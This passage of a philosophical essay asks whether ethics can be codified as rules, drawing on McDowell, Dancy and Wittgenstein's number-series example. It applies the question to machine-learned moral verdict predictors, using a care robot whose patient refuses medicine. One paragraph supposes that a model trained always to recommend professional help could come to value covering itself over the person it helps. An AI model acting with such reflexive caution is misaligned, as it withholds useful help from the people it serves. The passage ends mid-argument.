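# Can ethics be codified, and do systems that predict moral verdicts get genuinely new cases right?

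## Moral codes, moral verdicts and systems that predict them

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether ethics can be written down as a set of rules. Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill, who disagreed about much else, both held that general principles settle what a person ought to do. John McDowell argued in 1979 that a morally mature person knows something that no list of rules contains, and moral particularists, most prominently Jonathan Dancy, have developed this idea further. The dispute matters for computing because developers now build systems that learn from past human judgments and then output a judgment on whatever case a user describes. If McDowell is right, it is unclear what such a system could learn from a finite number of cases that would apply to a case unlike any of them.

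Call a judgment that a particular act is right, wrong, permissible, or good or bad to some degree a *verdict*.

### A patient refuses her medicine

In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems asked readers how far a care robot might go against an elderly woman's privacy and autonomy for the sake of her health. In their scenario, the robot looks after the safety and well-being of Annie, who lives at home. It has to remind her to take her prescribed medicine, and one day she refuses it. The robot might, for example, tell her family.

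Suppose the robot's designers give it the rule "if the patient refuses medicine she needs, tell the family". The rule gives a sensible answer in the case most people would imagine first, where the medicine is heart tablets and the patient has a daughter who calls every evening. But telling the family would wrong Annie if the tablets are for migraine, she understands exactly what she is giving up, and she has asked the robot to keep her refusals from a son who is looking for reasons to move her into a nursing home. The designers can add "unless she has asked for privacy", but the new rule gives the wrong answer if the tablets treat an infection that has left Annie confused, and she asks for privacy because of the confusion.

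Ethics is full of exceptions to exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of killing, which is wrong except in self-defence, but is still wrong if the defence goes well beyond what the attack called for. Particularists suspect that such a series may never end, though a few exceptions don't prove this. A defender of rules can answer that every version of Annie's case depends on whether she is making a competent choice of her own, so the rule "Respect competent choices" would cover them all. That answer is good but incomplete, because someone still has to judge how much confusion makes a choice incompetent given what is at stake, which could be a headache or sepsis.

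*Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, describes a small humanoid robot that researchers have built to remind a patient to take a medicine and to email an overseer, typically a doctor, if refusal becomes dangerous. The robot balances the benefit of the medicine, the harm of going without it and the patient's autonomy. The Andersons got its rule by giving a learning program cases in which people had already decided what was right. The program abstracted the principle that the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

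People have to make a good many judgments before that principle can be applied. The doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The designers have assumed that the patient is a competent adult and decided who will be told about a refusal. The principle does not account for Annie's scheming son. The Andersons thought it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to program a robot in advance for every situation, and they would not let machines decide alone where ethicists disagree.

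### What it would mean to codify ethics

A *codification* is a finite set of general rules that yields the correct verdict in every case, with no further judgment from whoever applies it. The *uncodifiability thesis* is the claim that no codification of a mature moral outlook is possible. People who say that ethics does not reduce to rules may mean this, but they may also mean any of the following:

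1. No usable rulebook exists.
2. No finite statement in non-moral terms sorts right acts from wrong ones.
3. Sound moral judgment does not depend on principles.

Whether people could use a moral rulebook is a practical question, and a rule can be useful while falling well short of codifying ethics. Pekka Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, separates principles that serve as standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from principles that serve as guides, which help a conscientious person act well more reliably than she would without them. "Killing is wrong except in self-defence" may be a good guide for nearly everybody even if it misdescribes some possible killings, while an exact standard might be too complex for anyone to follow. People also need judgment to apply a guide. In H. L. A. Hart's example, a park bans vehicles, and somebody has to decide whether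 a statue of a jeep, put up as a war memorial, breaks the ban.

The claim about non-moral terms concerns whether there are principles to state, regardless of who might use them. The restriction to non-moral terms rules out trivial successes such as "murder is always wrong", which has no exceptions if "murder" means wrongful killing, but which nobody could use to find out which killings are wrong. It still allows another trivial success. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they, or the worlds around them, also differ in some other way (supervenience). So if Annie's robot was right to keep quiet, any act exactly like that one, in a world exactly like that one, is also right. This generalization is true but useless as a rule. As Väyrynen points out, a complete description of the world includes irrelevant facts, such as whether the act happened east of Hollywood,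 and may be too complex for a human mind. Combining all such descriptions would produce a table, possibly an endless one. The open question is whether right acts share some pattern that would shorten it.

The last claim on the list is *moral particularism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* says that perhaps its strongest defensible version is that there may be some moral principles, but the rationality of moral thought in no way depends on them. One can reject this and still accept that ethics is uncodifiable, as W. D. Ross did. He thought that principles identify what counts for and against an act, such as the fact that it breaks a promise, but that no principle settles how such considerations combine in a given case. Particularists think good judgment can do without even Ross's principles, because a feature that counts against one act may count in favour of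 another.

A computer can apply a rulebook far too long for a person to use, so the lack of one that people could use is no obstacle to a machine. A trained system is also finite, since it consists of a program and a fixed, though enormous, list of numbers. If such a system gave the correct verdict on every case, anyone who denied that ethics can be stated finitely would have to explain why the system is not such a statement. Particularism could still be true, because the correct verdicts might follow a pattern that good judges don't rely on.

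### How developers make a verdict predictor

A *verdict predictor* is a system that developers train or prompt to output the verdict that people would give on a described case. Suppose a team wants one for home-care robots. It writes ten thousand short descriptions, such as "the patient refuses her heart tablets and the robot phones her daughter", asks five people whether the robot did wrong in each, and uses the majority answer as the label. The team holds back a thousand cases and fits a model to the other nine thousand. At first the model's outputs are close to guesswork. A fitting procedure compares each output with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The team then runs the model on the thousand held-back cases and counts how often its output matches the label. It tests on held-back cases because a model can fit its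 training examples by nearly memorizing them.

Still, the thousand held-back cases came from the same writers, with the same habits of imagination, as the rest. The *training distribution* is the range of cases from which the training examples came, together with how often each sort turns up. A good score on held-back cases is evidence only about more cases of those sorts. For example, *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) reports earlier experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues in which participants found it less acceptable for a robot than for a human carer to medicate a patient by force, but equally acceptable for either to respect a refusal. A predictor fitted only to cases about human carers would be liable to mispredict verdicts about the robot, and no number of held-back cases about human carers would reveal the mistake.

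Developers train a large language model such as Claude or GPT to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. They don't have to fit it to a table of moral labels. A user describes Annie's case in a prompt, asks whether the robot should tell the son, and gets a reply that draws on whatever the training text contained, including advice columns and nursing textbooks. This breadth probably helps with unusual cases, but it also makes the training distribution very hard to describe, and a scenario that looks new to the tester may have been in the text. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey of 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that 66 used fixed sets of test cases, and they warn that newer models may have trained on the widely available ones.

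Both routes usually start from a description in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant details. A real robot in Annie's flat would have hours of sound and video, most of it irrelevant. Snoswell and colleagues found that only one of the 69 evaluations required the model to find those details in a raw stream of information.

### Three grades of novelty

A case can be new to a predictor in more than one way, and the kind of newness strongly affects what a test result shows.

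The mildest kind of novelty is *new wording*, where a familiar case is described in unfamiliar words. For example, "The patient refuses her tablets" becomes "Mrs A. has pushed the pill cup away again and says she is done with it". Nothing morally important has changed, so the verdict should stay the same.

A *new combination* is a case whose features are familiar individually but haven't appeared together before. Suppose the training cases included patients who wanted privacy and patients whose refusal endangered somebody else, but no patient to whom both applied. In the new case, Annie has tuberculosis, wants nobody told, and expects her granddaughter for the weekend. The predictor has examples of how each consideration affects the verdict separately and must predict the verdict when both are present, a step for which Ross thought there was no principle.

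In a case of a *new kind*, features that always went together separate. *Machine Ethics in Care* discusses a proposal to design care robots as "moral avatars" of their users, in order to enhance the users' autonomy. Imagine that Annie's robot is one, acting on a faithful model of her own values. It messages her daughter because those values recommend it, while Annie, perfectly lucid, objects. If a nurse did this, somebody else would have overruled Annie. With the avatar it is less clear that anybody else has. What Annie's values recommend and what Annie says she wants have come apart, and past verdicts about broken confidences mostly took the two together. (Living wills already separate them a little, so the line between a new combination and a new kind is not sharp.)

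### Matching people and being right

A high score can show that a system predicts what people would say about a moral question, but not whether their answer is correct or even settled.

Polling can settle whether a system's outputs match what people would say, but what people would say can depend on the question. Soares and colleagues showed each of 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, one of eight versions of a story about a carer, human or robot, whose patient refuses medicine. Participants found the carer's conduct more acceptable when the carer respected the refusal. They also rated that carer as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one who put the patient's health first. A predictor trained on answers to "was this acceptable?" might well lean the opposite way on the same story from one trained on answers to "would you trust this carer?"

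A poll cannot settle whether the majority is right, just as a program that forecasts jury decisions well will also forecast the wrongful convictions. Yet Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of their 69 evaluations scored models against a reference standard, such as the answers of paid crowds or experts, while only 10 tested whether a verdict fell within reasonable bounds. They object that there is often no single correct answer to use as the standard where reasonable people can disagree. The objection seems strong for Annie and her son, but hard cases do not make every case open. It is much weaker for the question of whether a robot may hold down a lucid woman over a migraine tablet.

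Wide variation in the responses to Vanderelst and Willems's survey would not show that ethical behaviour is a matter of opinion, though they wrote that it would. Some respondents may have reasoned badly or pictured a different family. For the same reasons, unanimity would not have proved them right. If the case is of a new kind, another possibility is that the concept people are using does not cover it. Respondents would no doubt answer if asked whether the avatar's message was Annie's own decision, but their earlier use of the words may not have settled the answer.

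### Advice and rules in 2026

People already bring such questions to language models in large numbers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of a random sample of a million conversations from March and April of that year, users sought guidance on what to do in their own lives. The company sorted these conversations under nine headings, including ethics. The largest was health and wellness, with 27%. Much of this is not moral advice in any strict sense, though a question about what to do when one's mother has stopped taking her tablets could fit several of the headings. Some questions carried high stakes, including those about medication doses and infant care, and some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

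Anthropic has also had to decide how far to codify its model's conduct. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, weighs clear rules against cultivated judgment. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and leave less room for manipulation, but they often fail to anticipate every situation. The document generally favours judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions. One reason is specific to trained models. A model that learned always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this did the person no good, might generalize to caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This is a position on which rulebooks are usable, and it leaves open whether a finite statement of ethics exists. In situations nobody foresaw, Anthropic is therefore relying on what the model has learned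 from the cases available to it.

The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that its philosopher Josh May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other universities argue in *Nature* that current methods do not prove moral competence in AI models. They consider such proof critical before anyone relies on a model to decide, for example, who receives an organ transplant.

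## McDowell's argument from the number series

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that kindness is a form of knowledge. A kind person reliably does the kind thing when a situation calls for it. Her reason for acting is that the situation calls for it, so she must have noticed that it does, whereas a lioness defends her cubs blindly. The kind person has a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement, rather like a power of perception, and what she notices through a reliable sensitivity counts as knowledge.

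If a virtue leads only to right conduct, kindness must involve noticing rights as well as feelings, and being able to tell when a right is what matters. Suppose a man will be upset if his sister reads their father's will, and she has a right to read it. Someone who only ever tried to spare people's feelings would wrongly keep it from her. Since any consideration may occur alongside any other, McDowell thinks that there is really only one *moral sensitivity*, a general ability to see what matters in a situation and what it requires, and that people use words like "kind" and "fair" to sort its results. (He claims that a virtuous person can tell what the right answer is when there is one, not that there always is one.) It follows that nobody who is ever unfair is fully kind. This is hard to accept, but the argument about rules doesn't depend on it.

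It is natural to ask what exactly such a person knows. Aristotle's *practical syllogism* offers a form for the answer. It has a general major premiss, a minor premiss about the situation, and a conclusion about what to do:

- One should comfort a friend who is in trouble.
- Sam is a friend, is in trouble, and would welcome company.
- So one should go and see Sam.

If the major premiss is a rule, anyone who knows the rule and the facts can deduce the conclusion. A complete set of such rules would codify ethics.

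The difficulty is that more than one premiss may apply. Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, imagines a driver who stops to push a stranger's car out of a snow bank. This is a good thing to do if she is on her way home from work, but the wrong thing to do if she is taking a badly injured friend to hospital, although the same concern for people in trouble would explain it equally well in both cases. A ranking of concerns would settle which one to act on, but McDowell holds that nobody could draw up a ranking in advance that covers every predicament. On his account, the good driver's whole view of how to live shows in the way the friend's injury stands out to her, and only once it stands out is there a minor premiss for a syllogism.

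McDowell makes the same claim about codes in general. However subtle and thoughtful the person who writes the code, she will inevitably find cases where applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong. She needn't have changed her mind, because no formula ever captured what she thought.

McDowell calls it a prejudice to assume that consistent action must always be explicable as obedience to a principle that somebody could formulate. Because of this assumption, many people find it hard to see what makes the driver's two verdicts consistent if no principle connects them, or how she differs from someone who decides on a whim. McDowell attacks the assumption with an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

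### The pupil who writes 1004

A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil is baffled, because he thinks he has gone on in the same way.

The first 500 numbers don't rule this out, because they fit "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that" as well as they fit "add 2". The nth term of the teacher's series is 2n. The formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, because one of the brackets is zero for each of those terms, but its fifth term is 10 + 24 = 34. Multiplying the product of the brackets by a suitable constant can make the fifth term any number. A similar formula with 500 brackets matches the teacher's series up to 1000 and can then continue with any number. A longer run of correct answers eliminates some of the rival formulas but always leaves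 infinitely many.

Asking the pupil doesn't help much. He may say "I'm adding 2 each time", but, as the philosopher Roderick Long observes, anything he says is more behaviour that people could interpret in various ways.

The usual explanation of a correct run is that the pupil has grasped the rule, which is easy to picture as a mechanism in his mind that reliably produces the right numbers. In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom considers four accounts of this mechanism. The pupil might have every answer in mind, but there are infinitely many. He might have a few examples in mind together with the thought "and so on", but that doesn't explain how he knows how to go on. He might have a further rule for interpreting "and so on", but that rule would itself need interpreting. Finally, grasping the rule might simply be a disposition to write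 certain numbers, but then whatever he is disposed to write is correct, and the pupil who is disposed to write 1004 hasn't made a mistake.

Simplicity seems a good reason to expect 1002, but it depends on a standard of what counts as simple. If "add 2" is simpler than its rivals, it explains the first 500 numbers better, and scientists choose between theories that fit the same data in much this way. But the strange pupil may find his own continuation the simple one. People who share the teacher's standard will agree with the teacher. Anyone who wants to claim more than this agreement has to hold that 1002 is the most natural continuation in itself, whatever any creature finds natural. Dodd (2023), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, calls this view hard platonism. Unless it is true, a learner who gets from the examples to 1002 has added something that the examples didn't contain.

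### Confidence without a hidden formula

McDowell thinks people are entitled to be confident that their neighbours won't suddenly write 1004, and he says explicitly that he is not making a sceptical point. He argues against the idea that this confidence rests on an inference to a mental mechanism. The run of correct answers is the evidence both for the mechanism and for the next answer being correct, so inferring a mechanism first adds no support for the prediction. Introspection doesn't help either, because the strange pupil could have said at 998, "I know that I, at least, won't go astray."

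McDowell takes his account of what the confidence really rests on from Stanley Cavell, an American philosopher who had written about how people learn words. Children learn a word in a few contexts and then use it in others, and nothing guarantees that they will extend it as their elders do. On the whole they do, because they share their elders' interests, feelings and sense of humour, and their sense of what is similar to what, what counts as a rebuke and what counts as forgiveness. Cavell sums this up as "all the whirl of organism Wittgenstein calls 'forms of life'". A *form of life* is the set of shared responses, interests and practices that leads people to go on in the same way.

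Cavell found this thought terrifying as well as simple. McDowell calls the feeling vertigo. He thinks people escape it into a consoling myth, in which rules are like rails that run on ahead and a mind that has grasped a rule is like a wheel locked onto the rail. His cure is to stop trying to inspect the practice from outside. Someone wholeheartedly adding numbers or comforting a friend isn't in a position to wonder whether the activity is an illusion.

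His account of moral teaching follows from this. A child learns what to do in a few instances, hears some talk about why, and then judges cases that nobody has discussed with her. McDowell finds it easier to believe that the examples change which situations look alike to her, given that she already shares her teachers' nature and form of life. Working out a general formula from so little would be at least as remarkable, since she would have had to guess a formula that none of her teachers could state. McDowell's explanation is plausible, but he calls it a remarkable fact and doesn't try to say what the shared nature consists of, or how much of it a learner needs.

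McDowell also concedes, in a parenthesis, that someone might have a good scientific case, based on a *physiological* mechanism, for expecting the pupil not to write 1004. The mechanism would then not be an idle addition, because there would be evidence for it apart from the run of numbers. This concession limits the argument a good deal, since it means the argument doesn't count against predicting what people will do, or what moral verdicts they will give, by studying whatever produces the behaviour.

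McDowell thinks such a forecast would still leave something out. He imagines a pupil who reaches 1000 and correctly writes 1002, 1004, but feels detached. The numbers no longer strike him as the right ones, and it is as if he were continuing from sheer habit rather than reason. A forecast of the numbers he writes would be perfectly accurate. But ordinary confidence in a pupil includes the expectation that he will see *why* 1002 comes next, which the forecast doesn't cover. McDowell doesn't discuss what this distinction would mean for a machine, which may have only the mechanism.

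### Arithmetic has a rule

A number series is an odd example to use in an argument against codes, because the series has a code. "Add 2" is a finite rule that gives the right next number every time, and a pocket calculator can apply it. So the example of the strange pupil can't show that practices depending on a form of life have no formula, since the practice in the example has one.

McDowell accepts that one can explain each step of the series as a deduction from a general premiss, and he notes that ethics, unlike mathematics, has hard cases, meaning disputes that no argument resolves. He denies only that mathematics can do without the shared sense of what is similar to what. The number series therefore answers an objection to the uncodifiability thesis but doesn't positively support the thesis. People who say that moral judgments can't be consistent without a formula behind them assume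 that a formula would secure consistency on its own, but the pupil can recite the formula and still write 1004.

The series also suggests caution about arguments that ethics can't be codified. "Add 2" is a short rule that covers infinitely many numbers. Any moral consideration may occur alongside any other, but that alone doesn't rule out a moral code, just as the endless supply of pairs of numbers doesn't rule out a rule for addition. A code would be ruled out if the verdicts on those combinations followed no pattern. *Different Ways to Follow Rules?*, a paper on Wittgenstein and ethics, distinguishes concepts whose conditions of application are fixed in advance from open-ended ones. If "cruel" is open-ended in a way that "even number" is not, the comparison with arithmetic fails for the kind of concept a defender of codes would want to apply it to.

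Another difference is that nearly everybody writes 1002, while morally serious people now disagree about a great deal. Wallace suggests that the best model for McDowell's virtuous person is a connoisseur of wine, who can give reasons for preferring one bottle to another but has no principle that covers all wines. But people credit connoisseurs with insight only if the connoisseurs mostly agree. If each community has its own connoisseurs, it is unclear what claim their judgments have on anyone outside it. McDowell's best reply is that a well-chosen description often does bring someone to see a case differently, so present disagreement need not be final. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that people would end up agreeing.

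Dodd worries instead that McDowell makes too much depend on human reactions. Dodd separates which rule a person is following from what that rule requires. Training and shared human nature plausibly explain why ordinary pupils are following "add 2" and not one of its rivals. But if that is the rule, 1002 comes after 1000 whatever anybody thinks. Dodd argues that McDowell, in a 1984 paper, lets human practices help determine what the rule requires as well, so that even the hardness of diamonds would depend partly on us.

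Dodd seems right to keep the questions apart. McDowell's attack on the prejudice still works, because it depends only on the claim about how people come to follow one rule and not another. But the separation matters for new moral cases. If shared responses explain only how people come to have the concept of cruelty, then their agreement about a new case doesn't make them right about it.

### Whether codes always fail

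The argument now depends on the premiss that any code will sooner or later give an answer that strikes its author as wrong. McDowell says that the opposite view should seem quite implausible to an unprejudiced eye, and cites Aristotle. Wallace complains, mostly fairly, that this gives no reason for a general doubt about principles.

Wallace also thinks that talk of "mechanical application" caricatures the other side. A Kantian can accept a principle of helpfulness and also hold that it takes perception and imagination to see what would help a particular person in a particular culture. Chappell, in *Virtues and rules*, sorts rules by six distinctions, such as whether they are absolute or defeasible and whether they are vague or specific, and finds the charge of being mechanical plausible only for one narrow combination. An example is somebody who insists on paying a library fine just because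 it is due, when it is obvious that no one would mind if they didn't. The charge can be wrong even for that combination. The Roman general Regulus kept his oath to return to Carthage and face death by torture, and most commentators have thought this noble.

The best reply on McDowell's behalf is that these critics have conceded his point. A principle that takes judgment to apply is not a codification, so anyone who says that all serious moral principles take judgment to apply has accepted his thesis that ethics can't be codified. But the thesis then looks less interesting, because few of his opponents would have denied it. It matters most to someone writing rules for an ordinary computer program, which applies them mechanically.

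Wallace makes another point that is harder to answer. It is easy to believe that no set of principles spells out a good life in full, including which friendships to keep up and what work to care about. It is much less obvious that no set of principles could state the limits that morality places on how people pursue such things, and Kant's principle and its modern rivals are best understood as attempts to state those limits. Because McDowell's phrase "how to live" covers both, the claim about limits may seem more plausible than it is.

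McDowell gives a short argument for the premiss in a footnote. He says that if general considerations recommend a formula, it will contain terms that give rise to hard cases of their own. For example, people can disagree about who is competent, so there are hard cases for "Respect competent choices", the rule that looked as if it might settle what Annie's robot should do. The argument works well against formulas in moral or half-moral language. It is less clear whether it works against a very long formula in wholly non-moral terms. To rule out such a formula, McDowell also needs the claim that right acts share no non-moral pattern (shapelessness).

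The premise also has some historical support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that brilliant philosophers have long searched for true moral principles without finding any that win wide agreement, and that one possible explanation is that there are none. This is evidence for the premise, though people could also fail to agree on principles that were true. People can also disagree about whether a code has failed. When a code conflicts with someone's reaction to a case, a utilitarian may keep the code and distrust the reaction, and McDowell himself warns that selfish fantasy distorts what people see. He suggests that the conviction that something like utilitarianism *must* be right is another way of avoiding vertigo. That may explain why people hold the view, but it wouldn't show that the view is false.

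Aristotle did say that generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part. But Reid, in *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, points to a passage in the *Nicomachean Ethics* where Aristotle says that some actions, such as adultery, theft and homicide, can never be done rightly. McDowell's statement that Aristotle "consistently" held the for-the-most-part view is therefore too strong. This weakens his argument only slightly, because a few prohibitions cover little of life, and "theft" may already mean *wrongful* taking, just as "murder" may mean wrongful killing. Reid, who defends absolute prohibitions, also accepts that for some right actions no rule explains why they are right, and that people need judgment to apply the rules there are.

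### Rules that only count for or against

Peter Tsu, who has written both for and against McDowell's position, argues that uncodifiability follows only from McDowell's own conception of virtue. Tsu prefers a conception on which a virtuous person reasons with *pro tanto* rules, which specify what counts for or against an act but leave the overall verdict open. A code made of such rules isn't refuted by the cases that refute an absolute code. If a lie is the only way to save a life, an absolute rule against lying fails, but a pro tanto rule remains true because the lie still counts against the act, even though saving the life outweighs it.

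They leave it standing because it never gave a verdict. Someone still has to decide how much the lie matters against the life, and if no rule determines this, the pro tanto rules are not a codification. Ross was in this position, since he thought that no principle settles how such considerations combine. Tsu could answer by adding rules for weighing, but those would give verdicts, and McDowell's challenge would apply to them.

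McDowell can give a more radical reply, since he doesn't think that virtuous people weigh reasons in this way. When courage requires somebody to stay at her post, the danger is *silenced*, which means that in that situation she doesn't see it as any reason to leave, not even one that is outweighed. If so, "danger always counts against staying" is false.

This seems the weaker reply. A brave person who stays may lose her life, and it is strange to say that this gives her no reason at all to go. McDowell also allows, in another footnote, that whether courage requires her to face the risk depends partly on how grave it is compared with the importance of what she would achieve. That comparison comes before any silencing, and it looks very much like what pro tanto rules describe.

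Tsu's later work sides with McDowell. In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu (2020) argues that people notice what matters morally through a sensitivity embedded in their form of life, and that no finite list of rules could replace this sensitivity, because any feature can matter in the right context. The colour of a man's shoelaces, for example, matters if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones. This example is less damaging to rules than Tsu thinks, because "Do what you have promised" is one short rule that covers shoelaces and anything else that someone might promise, much as "add 2" covers numbers that nobody has yet written down. Tsu makes a stronger point in observing that a person may sincerely hold the rule and still, after a long day, fail to notice the shoelaces. A rulebook does not give people the ability to see when its rules apply.

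### Whether the series bears on the nature of morality

Gerald Lang argues that Wittgenstein's reflections on rules do not advance debates about the nature of morality. McDowell had used those reflections against *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral statements express attitudes and don't state facts. A non-cognitivist can say that calling an act courageous describes it, perhaps as showing determination in the face of conflict, and separately expresses approval.

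McDowell replied in 1981 that if the description in a word like "courageous" were separable from the approval, an outsider who made no sense of the approval could still learn the description, and could then predict which new acts the community would call courageous. He thought that no such outsider could do this. In a passage that Croom quotes, Lang denies that being able to separate the description from the approval guarantees being able to predict where people will apply the word.

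Croom answers that Lang has misread the argument, whose claim is only that the outsider should be able to master the word *in principle*. Croom adds the example of a man in a hospital who wants to read in peace and, with great determination, slaps every crying baby. He fits the description, but nobody would call him courageous. The example shows that the description was too crude, but not that every description would be, so a non-cognitivist can still look for a better one.

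Lang has a good case about the number series. If arithmetic depends on shared responses as much as ethics does, that dependence doesn't show whether moral statements express beliefs or attitudes. McDowell's best answer is that this helps him, because dependence on shared responses doesn't prevent 1002 from being the correct next number, so by itself it can't prevent a moral verdict from being correct. That removes one reason to deny that moral verdicts can be true, but it gives no reason to think that any of them are. The number series can't settle the dispute about courage, which depends on whether the acts that people call courageous have enough in common, described in non-moral terms, for an outsider to learn the pattern.

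## Broken promises: whether right and wrong acts share a learnable pattern

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, describes a woman who judges an act wrong because it broke a promise. She decides it was right when she learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, then returns to her first verdict when she learns that many more people died as a result. Her verdict changes with plain facts that an outsider with no grasp of the word "wrong" could check. The paper argues that such facts must contain a pattern, which people pick up when they learn moral words. If so, McDowell's outsider, who supposedly could not predict which new acts a community would call courageous, could in principle learn to do it.

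Simple addition can reproduce verdicts that go back and forth like this, even though they may seem hard to capture in rules. For example, a rule could score −1 for breaking a promise, +5 for saving a life and −20 for causing more than one death, and count an act as wrong if its total is below zero. Breaking a promise then totals −1, breaking it to save a life totals +4, and breaking it to save a life but also causing more than one death totals −16. The verdict changes twice, although the broken promise always contributes −1. Ross would have objected to the fixed numbers, but he agreed that a broken promise always counts against an act.

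### Reasons that change sides

Dancy disagrees. He holds *holism about reasons*, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count, in another. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he begins with an example about belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red look is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy insists that the look is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even a slight one that the drug outweighs.

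Dancy's moral examples are easier to dispute. In one, a person promises not to keep her next three promises, then promises to meet a colleague for lunch. Dancy suggests that the lunch promise may give her no reason to go, or even a reason to stay away. Ross could answer that she has made two conflicting promises and has some reason to keep each. Dancy's example of promises made under duress is stronger, because many people think a promise made at gunpoint doesn't bind at all. He also makes the reasonable presumption, though it is only a presumption, that if other reasons vary with context, moral reasons probably do too, unless somebody can say what makes them special.

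Holism is compatible with moral rules. Dancy sometimes said it wasn't, but later called that rash. *A Matter of Principle* (Schroeder 2007) explains that a generalization only has to sort the possible cases into those where a feature counts in favour, those where it counts against and those where it doesn't count. The drug example has such a rule: "If you have taken the drug, believe the opposite of what you see, and otherwise believe what you see." This rule covers every case, even though looking red is a reason for opposite beliefs in different cases.

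Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued this point at length, and their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), gives moral examples. On their reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make somebody happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, and otherwise counts for nothing. Someone could also hold that being good is the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, so that pleasure counts in some cases and not in others.

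Dancy replies that holism would make any such principle a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge answer that the principle is no accident if being good really is being a non-malicious pleasure. They are right about the logic, but the rule is hard to complete. Garrett Cullity, in Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), points out that malicious pleasures aren't the only ones that seem to give no reason. Some people enjoy the spectacle of harm without any malice, and others enjoy destroying things when nobody gets hurt. The only succinct way to cover all these exceptions seems to be to count only "innocuous" or "morally permissible" enjoyment, which puts a moral term in the rule. So a code in non-moral terms is compatible with holism, but may not exist.

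Dancy has a separate complaint about rules that grow in this way. Suppose the rule about promises becomes "you promised, what you promised isn't immoral, and nobody forced you". Dancy says that only the promise is a reason to act. The absence of force is an *enabling condition*, which lets the promise be a reason without being one itself. This seems a fair account of how people explain what they do. But it makes little difference to predicting verdicts, because anyone who knew all the enabling conditions could work out when a promise counts. Schroeder suspects that Dancy's real target is the view that every reason derives from some feature that is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. Dancy could be right to reject that view even if exceptionless generalizations cover every case.

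There may also be a limit to how irregular reasons can be. According to Berker's *Particular Reasons* (2007), particularists and many of their opponents agree that plain facts give rise to reasons, which together make an act right or wrong. Reasons can be combined without adding them up, as when someone choosing between two apartments lists the pros and cons and sees where the balance lies without giving any of them a number. But particularists hold that no finite rule describes either how facts give rise to reasons or how reasons combine. Berker argues that the phrase "a reason for action" then loses its meaning, because it depends on some constancy in at least one of those steps. This is a problem for how particularists state their view, but they could stop talking about reasons and still say that right and wrong follow no finite rule.

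### Cruel acts and what they have in common

To rule out a code, particularists need *shapelessness*, the claim that the acts falling under a moral concept share nothing that anyone could state in non-moral terms. Philosophers usually trace the idea to a passage in McDowell's 1981 paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following", which Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*. If someone lists acts that people call cruel and describes each in non-moral terms, McDowell writes, there may be no non-moral way to group just those acts together, however long the list. Someone limited to non-moral descriptions might then be unable to master the word "cruel" well enough to "go on to new cases".

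Margaret Little, another particularist, says that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party may all be cruel, while the pain a doctor causes with a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin describes a child who desperately wants some chocolate. Not sharing it might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If somebody has also just hurt her feelings and she needs comforting, sharing it might be kinder after all. Kirchin thinks such variations can continue indefinitely.

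McDowell says that there *may* be no non-moral grouping that matches a moral concept, and he is surely right that supervenience leaves this open. Supervenience means that two acts with exactly the same non-moral features must get the same verdict, but acts with different features may get the same verdict or different ones. Väyrynen, however, finds no direct argument in the literature that moral concepts actually are shapeless. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that they are shapeless for all anybody knows, and he adds that, for all he knows, they are not.

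Väyrynen also distinguishes two claims about shapelessness. The first is that no non-moral pattern is part of the *meaning* of a moral word. The second is that the acts to which the word correctly applies have no such pattern at all. A hedonist might hold that all and only pleasant things are good, but that people have to discover this by moral argument because it isn't part of what "good" means. The hedonist would then accept the first claim about "good" and reject the second. Only the second claim, if true, would prevent a patient outsider from finding a pattern.

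Even that claim may not rule out every sort of principle. Graham Oddie constructed a small model in which values are radically holistic and extremely shapeless, as he defines those terms, yet the principles that govern them are clearly codifiable. He concludes that holism and shapelessness are compatible with codification. Much depends on how strictly people define "shape". If a shape has to be a real resemblance between all the acts, a rule that can be stated might still sort acts that have no shape.

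### The argument from finite examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that moral concepts must have a shape, because people manage to learn them. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

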